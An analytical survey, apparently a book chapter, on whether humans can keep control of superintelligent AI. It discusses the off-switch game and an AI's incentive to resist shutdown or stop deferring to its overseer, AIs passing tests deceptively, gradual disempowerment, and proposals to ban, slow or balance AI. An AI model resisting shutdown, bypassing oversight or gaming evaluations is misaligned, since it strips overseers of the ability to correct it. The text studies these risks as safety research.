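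*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea relies on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AIs want, whether aliens are rational and expansionist, and whether very different minds come to think alike. It also raises the possibility that the idea is mostly unfalsifiable. Bostrom accepts that the host may be divided and that people know little about its norms. This makes the proposal hard to act on, because for every host that would reward a choice, we can imagine another that would punish it.

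If the universe is very large, it probably contains advanced civilisations, but most would be too far away ever to affect us physically. They could influence us only if we guessed how they would respond to a prediction of our behaviour, and changed our behaviour as a result. A god, or beings running our world as a simulation, could act on us directly, but their existence is much more disputed.

Power also doesn't give anyone moral authority. The travellers' wishes count because they share the compartment, not because they are strong, and if intelligence and goals can vary independently, an ancient civilisation could be both brilliant and cruel. These objections still leave us with a modest recommendation to build machines that can live with others and don't want everything. That is also good advice for dealing with people, so we lose little by following it even if there is no host.

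### Aliens and AI compared

| | Artificial intelligence | Extraterrestrials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the goals | Developers, though imperfectly | The aliens' own history, or machines they built |
| Warning | People can study weaker systems first, though progress may be sudden | From none to many millions of years |
| Distance | On Earth, connected to the systems people rely on | Light years at least |
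| Evidence that they exist | Machines already beat people in some fields, though no superintelligence exists | None found so far |
| What humans can do | Shape the goals, test the systems, delay or refuse to build them | Search, limit signals, prepare and perhaps spread |

How much warning we would have before aliens arrived depends on their distance and speed. Light from their departure would reach us before they did, and if we ignore the expansion of the universe, the gap is distance ÷ speed − distance ÷ speed of light. We would have about ten million years' warning of a visible frontier that set out from a billion light years away at 99% of the speed of light. For a probe travelling at the same speed from 50 light years away, we would have about six months, provided we detected the launch.

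Aliens might spare people for the same reasons an AI might, such as gains from trade or a little kindness. But an AI trained on human writing starts with human concepts and languages, whereas aliens would at first share only mathematics and physics with us.

The main argument for working on AI first is that we can influence it. People are choosing the goals of their machines now, but we had no say in the goals of any aliens, and Hanson and colleagues estimate that we won't meet them for hundreds of millions of years. The choices people make about AI also affect how any such meeting goes, since the machines may represent us.

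Baum and colleagues warn that a message from space might contain a computer virus or persuade people to build a destructive device. If the device were an AI, aliens would have chosen its goals and could send its design across the galaxy at the speed of light, but someone on Earth would still have to build it and switch it on.

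## Can humans keep steering once they are no longer the most capable agents?

Stuart Russell asks how people could keep power, for ever, over entities more powerful than themselves. Alan Turing raised the same problem in a 1951 radio talk, which *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) quotes. He suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, though he thought that even then humans should feel greatly humbled. Having to keep power for ever makes the problem much harder. With a 1% chance each year of permanently losing control, people would have only a 37% chance of still having it after a century.

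### Whether anyone was steering before

Robin Hanson doubts that any generation has controlled the long-run future. In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"* (2012), he argues that it matters little whether our descendants are machines or flesh. Either way, they could be more capable than us and want different things, and people have always had that worry about their descendants. He writes that parents have long tried to pass on their values "with modest success". *The Ride of Our Lives* (2022) compares us to children on a fairground ride whose steering wheel doesn't control it.

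The spread of farming supports this view. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that kings, slavery and epidemics should follow. Early farmers were often shorter and less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming spread because it could feed far more people on the same land.

People have sometimes corrected particular harms once they noticed them. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer is now recovering. Past societies also ran on human work, so they had to keep enough people fed, healthy and willing to cooperate, whether or not anyone was steering. A society that runs on machines would not have to do this. Hanson's history is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because even people who never steered much could lose that protection.

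### The off-switch game

The simplest test of control is whether a machine would let people switch it off. Almost any goal gives it a reason to refuse because, as Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. He proposes to weaken that reason by building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues modeled this idea as a game between a human and a robot.

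The robot wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Imagine a robot gardener that is thinking of cutting down an old tree. There is a probability of 0.8 that the owner wants more light, which would make the action worth +10 to her. There is also a probability of 0.2 that she loves the tree, which would make it worth −20. If she always chooses correctly, the robot's options are worth:

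- Act at once: (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 20) = 4
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for her decision: (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 8

Waiting is best because it keeps the possible gain and removes the possible loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

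Now suppose that the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad:

- If the action is good: 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 = 8 − 8e
- If the action is bad: 0.2 × e × (−20) = −4e
- Total value of waiting: 8 − 12e

Acting at once is still worth 4, so waiting is better only while e is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't understand driving.

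They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve:

gain from waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

- μ is the value that the robot expects the action to have, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures its uncertainty.
- s is how much the human's chance of approving rises, on average, for each extra unit of value.
- c is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess.

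The part with μ and c is what the robot would lose if interruptions came at random. The part with σ and s is what it gains because a sensible human's interruptions carry information. For a robot that is certain, σ is zero, so it gains nothing by waiting.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that first learns from what the human tells it about her preferences. If she can make mistakes, the robot will defer to her only if it is uncertain about those preferences. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, because the robot can't always trust her to be rational, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out.

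### When the machine knows more

The robot's reason to wait gets weaker as it learns more about the owner. If p is its confidence that the action is good, waiting pays only while e is below 2(1 − p) ÷ (2 − p):

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Human error rate below which waiting is better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5% |
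| 99% | 9.7 | 2% |

A robot that used to ask its owner could stop asking even if she was still right 95% of the time. If the decisions also became harder for her to understand, her error rate would rise while the limit fell.

Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with too little confidence in its own judgement is of little use, and that this problem worsens as the robot has more actions to choose from. Encouraging machines to accept oversight may therefore be hardest for the most complex decisions.

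If the robot stops asking because it has become better at giving the owner what she wants, no harm is done as long as its confidence is justified. But suppose it is 99% sure when it should be 80% sure, and the owner errs 10% of the time. The robot acts at once and achieves an average payoff of 4, when waiting for her decision would have achieved 6.8. An off switch is most valuable when a machine is overconfident, but overconfidence also weakens the machine's incentive to keep one.

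A second reply is that people are the best authority on their own wishes, even if a machine knows far more about everything else. The machine could explain the consequences before they decide, so they would make fewer errors. This works for the tree, because the owner can picture her garden without it, but it works less well for a plan whose consequences take an expert a year to grasp.

People may also value making their own decisions. If having the final say is worth 2 to the owner, a robot that is 80% confident will defer to her as long as she errs less than 50% of the time, up from 33%. For a robot that is 99% confident, the limit rises from 2% to 22%. Even a robot that was certain would defer if she erred less than 20% of the time. This is the most promising reply, because the robot still has a reason to defer as it learns. But somebody has to build that value into the robot, and it has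 to be large enough to matter when the stakes are high.

The game also assumes that the robot is trying to do what is best for the human. If it had some unrelated goal, it would learn nothing from her decision about how to achieve that goal, and it would have no reason to wait for her. The game therefore models a problem that arises after developers have given a machine roughly the right aim. It further assumes that her decision is the robot's only source of information about her wishes, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation.

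### Checking instead of finding

People might be able to judge work that they could never have produced. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole went to the blackboard at a meeting in New York and, without speaking, multiplied two numbers:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

The result equals 2⁶⁷ − 1, a number whose factors nobody had known. He said finding them had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone in the audience could check them in a few minutes.

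Machine-checked proofs extend this advantage to arguments too long for a person to follow. Mathematicians checked the AI proofs of 2026 with Lean, which relies on a small core program that checks every proof the same way, regardless of who wrote it or why. People can therefore accept a proof from a machine they don't trust.

The same method works for some software. In 2009 an Australian team finished a proof that seL4, the central part of an operating system, does exactly what its specification requires. Proving this for about 8,700 lines of code took around 20 person-years. If AI could produce such proofs with little human work, people could refuse to run important software without one. Existing software has many flaws. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI that found nearly a thousand in Linux, a widely used operating system, that could let an ordinary user gain extra privileges.

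But a proof only shows that a program matches its specification, and people can specify the wrong thing. The seL4 proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly. Most important decisions have no specification. Nobody can formally define what would make a tax reform or a peace treaty good, and the results may take decades to appear.

Checking an answer isn't always easier than finding it. A grandmaster can confirm that a chess program's move is legal but often can't tell whether it is the best one, because that takes the same skill as finding it. Proving that a tour of Sweden's towns and villages was the shortest possible took over a year longer than finding the tour. Other work is easy to check, but there is too much of it for people to review. Genewein and colleagues also describe an AI that translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks.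 A careful reviewer who read 500 lines an hour would need 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Automatic tests can compare the old program with the new one, but only in the situations that somebody thought to test.

Researchers hope AI assistants will help people check the work of more capable systems, but experiments generally find that oversight gets less reliable as the overseer falls further behind the system. In the off-switch game, checking corresponds to lowering the human's error rate. Checking should do most to preserve human authority in mathematics and well-specified software, and least in politics, strategy and business, where much of the power lies.

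### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control even if every machine let them switch it off. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described one way this could happen, which they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they can't work without human cooperation. People can vote or choose what to buy, but they can also refuse to work, fight or obey. If AI takes over the work, these institutions will no longer need that cooperation and may slowly stop serving people.

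In the economy, businesses replace workers and then managers with AIs that cost less and decide faster. People lose their wages and, with them, most of their influence as customers. Companies then increasingly make what other AI-run companies buy.

Competition can shift decisions away from humans even if most managers dislike it. Suppose that companies whose decisions need human approval grow by 5% a year, and that companies without this requirement start with 1% of the market and grow by 15%. Even if no company changes its policy, the companies that don't require approval will have half the market after about 50 years, or after about 13 if they grow by 50% a year.

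Culture has so far needed people to create and pass on ideas. Communities whose beliefs left them hungry or childless tended to lose ground to others. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the argument, agrees that this constraint has limited cultures to those that let people live and work. Once AIs do the work and produce most of the stories, news and conversation, a belief could spread widely even if it harms the people who hold it.

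Governments depend on citizens for taxes, administration and defence. In February 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on crowds in Petrograd joined the protesters instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. A government that had automated police and officials and got its revenue from AI companies would have little to fear from a mutiny or a tax strike. States funded by oil already depend less on their taxpayers, and many give their citizens little say.

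Each loss of human control makes the others more likely. AI companies can spend their profits lobbying for fewer requirements for human approval, and AI-made media can persuade the public to accept the change. Eventually, laws and budgets may be too complicated for anyone to follow without help from the AI systems they are meant to govern.

### Would everyone lose influence?

The main criticism is that machines don't need to own anything. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AIs earn no wages, their owners receive all the income from their work. Even if AIs did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. A few owners and officials would then become extremely powerful while everyone else lost influence. The notes suggest that everyone losing power to AIs that do what they are meant to do is about ten times less likely. The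 dozens of people who run the leading companies and states could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming, and they are few enough to reach an agreement.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, an online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, a critic asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. One of the paper's co-authors replies that many shareholders, and even many chief executives, already understand little of what their companies do. The critic answers that companies still make money for their shareholders. The co-author expects the critic's assumption about AI rights to prove the weakest. This creates a difficulty for Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs own property, because the rights that give AIs a reason to keep the peace would also let them accumulate wealth.

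Saving could matter as much as ownership. The discussion quotes an example from Paul Christiano in which AIs with their own goals control 1% of the world's resources and devote all of it to influencing the future, while people control 99% and devote a tenth of it:

1 ÷ (1 + 9.9) = 9%

The AIs' share of influence is about nine times their share of resources. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss that leaves people with most of the influence, and a majority could reduce the loss by taxing savings.

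For most people, it would matter little whether power had passed to machines or to a few dozen humans nobody could remove. It would matter more in the long run, because those humans might later share power, or at least want some of what other people want.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that the theory includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People facing unemployment would organise, vote, strike and break things. The expectation of superintelligent machines could be enough to cause a sudden break in society before the machines exist, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

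Resistance seems likely, but most of its methods work only while people are still needed. Workers whom an employer has already replaced can't put pressure on it by striking. This also weakens the suggestion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that we can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges. We would understand the problem better later, but we would have less power to act on it. Obedient AIs wouldn't necessarily warn us, either. A participant in the online discussion suggests a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", by which an AI that only satisfies people's preferences can't make them wiser. If people prefer not to think about an unpleasant subject, such an AI will help them avoid it.

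### Not building superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that nobody build a superintelligence. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, and so can't choose what goals the systems will end up with. People learned to build safe aircraft by studying crashes, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban that covers large collections of AI chips and research into more efficient methods.

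The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which the Future of Life Institute organised, calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, as well as the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

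The best argument for a ban is that waiting is usually reversible and losing control might not be. People could lift the ban in twenty years if they learned how to proceed safely. But about 60 million people die each year, and waiting would delay a superintelligence that might prevent many of those deaths if it cared about people.

The biggest objection is enforcement. Inspectors can find a data centre that uses as much power as a city, but the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. If algorithms continued to become three times as efficient each year, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take:

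- after 5 years: 100,000 ÷ 3⁵ = about 410 chips
- after 10 years: 100,000 ÷ 3¹⁰ = about 2 chips

A ban on chips alone would therefore eventually fail, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares also want to restrict research. Restricting research would presumably make progress much slower, but ideas are harder to police than data centres, and policing them would give some authority a great deal of power over science. The Statement's temporary ban could also become permanent, because scientists may find it hard to agree that a superintelligence is safe when they have never studied one.

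### Slowing down

Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic builds some of the most capable models, argued for slower AI progress in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

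Ord gives several reasons to slow down recursive self-improvement in particular. It would probably speed up AI development more than safety research or society's ability to respond. It could also produce such large jumps between models that people never learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. A single AI with bad goals could also corrupt all its successors. Governments or companies could slow it by limiting how much capability may increase each month, requiring a pause at certain levels, or banning some methods.

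Faster progress also makes a small lead more decisive. Effective compute now grows about tenfold a year, so a company three months ahead has 1.8 times as much as its rival. If it grew a thousandfold a year, the same lead would give the company 5.6 times as much.

Slowing down is easier to agree on than a ban, since companies can still sell products and share some of the benefits. But each company or country does better by slowing down a little less than the others. Voluntary promises are weakest when a competitor is about to take the lead, and agreements between companies to limit progress may break competition law. The extra time also helps only if people use it to make AI safer.

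### Shaping goals

The strongest argument for putting most of the effort into alignment is that people would have much less need to control a superintelligence if developers could give it the right goals. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and argues that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent.

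People may be unable to recognise a good superintelligence the way adults can recognise a good adult. A superintelligence could behave perfectly in every test either because it shared people's goals or because it understood what the testers wanted to see. If only one that shares people's goals deserves to be in charge, people have to be able to tell the difference before they hand over power.

It is also unclear which human goals the machine should adopt. People disagree with one another, and each person's own wishes conflict. If a choice has one good consequence and one bad one, an adviser can change what people want by drawing attention to either. An AI that resolves such conflicts for us will partly decide what our values are. Participants in the *Gradual Disempowerment* discussion disagree about whether the results would be sensible. One of them thinks reasoning from inconsistent values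 could lead to almost any conclusion, though he notes that existing AIs have been surprisingly sane.

### Enhancing humans

People could try to stay in charge by becoming more intelligent themselves. This wouldn't require us to put human values into a machine, because enhanced people would start with them. Yudkowsky and Soares see human enhancement as one of the best uses of the time a ban would give us.

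The main objection to human enhancement is that it is too slow. Embryo selection offers modest gains, and a child born in 2027 wouldn't finish a doctorate until the early 2050s. Connecting brains to computers might help sooner, but faster connections won't speed up a mind that makes decisions at about ten bits a second. A digital copy of a person's brain could run as fast as its hardware allowed, but nobody knows how to make one. Enhancement would also leave most people dependent on a few enhanced ones, who might be no kinder than other powerful people.

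### Balancing many AIs

Another proposal is to have many AIs with different owners and designs, so that none can dominate and each can watch the others. Human societies constrain powerful people and companies in roughly this way. The proposal also doesn't require anyone to get any single AI exactly right.

How reliably a group of AIs can catch dangerous plans depends on how different the AIs are. Suppose five AIs each miss a dangerous plan 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 times. If they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, all five will miss it 10% of the time. Leading models learn from similar data by similar methods, so the true figure probably lies somewhere in between.

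A balance of power among AIs also would not necessarily protect people, just as American property law did not protect the Sioux. Evenly matched AIs might settle their disputes at people's expense. A balance would help people most if some of the AIs were reliably on people's side.

### Accepting successors

Hanson argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that people should stop treating future AIs as rivals. He says that AIs are literally our descendants, and that fighting them for being strange would be an evolutionary mistake because natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, including those that turn out different.

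The strongest part of this argument is about fairness between generations. Most of us don't think the people of 1600 had a right to keep the world as they liked it, and many of them would have hated how it turned out. If our successors had full lives and cared about things worth caring about, we might be wrong to prevent them from existing just to stay in charge. Ruling groups have also lost power without disaster. The British aristocracy, for example, lost most of its influence as Britain industrialised, but many of its members stayed rich.

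Natural selection gives us no reason to favour AIs, though. It favours genes that spread, and AIs don't carry ours. People also don't have to want what selection favours, which is why they can choose to use contraception. Human children inherit much of human nature along with their parents' lessons, so even rebellious ones usually value friendship and dislike pain. Similarly, the aristocrats handed power to people who needed the same food and lived under the same laws. An AI might have none of this in common with us, and might not be conscious at all.

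Someone who accepts Hanson's view still has a reason to care which successors we get, just as parents who are happy for their children to go their own way usually try to bring them up well first. Whoever builds the first superintelligence would also be choosing successors for everyone, including billions of people who never agreed to have successors.
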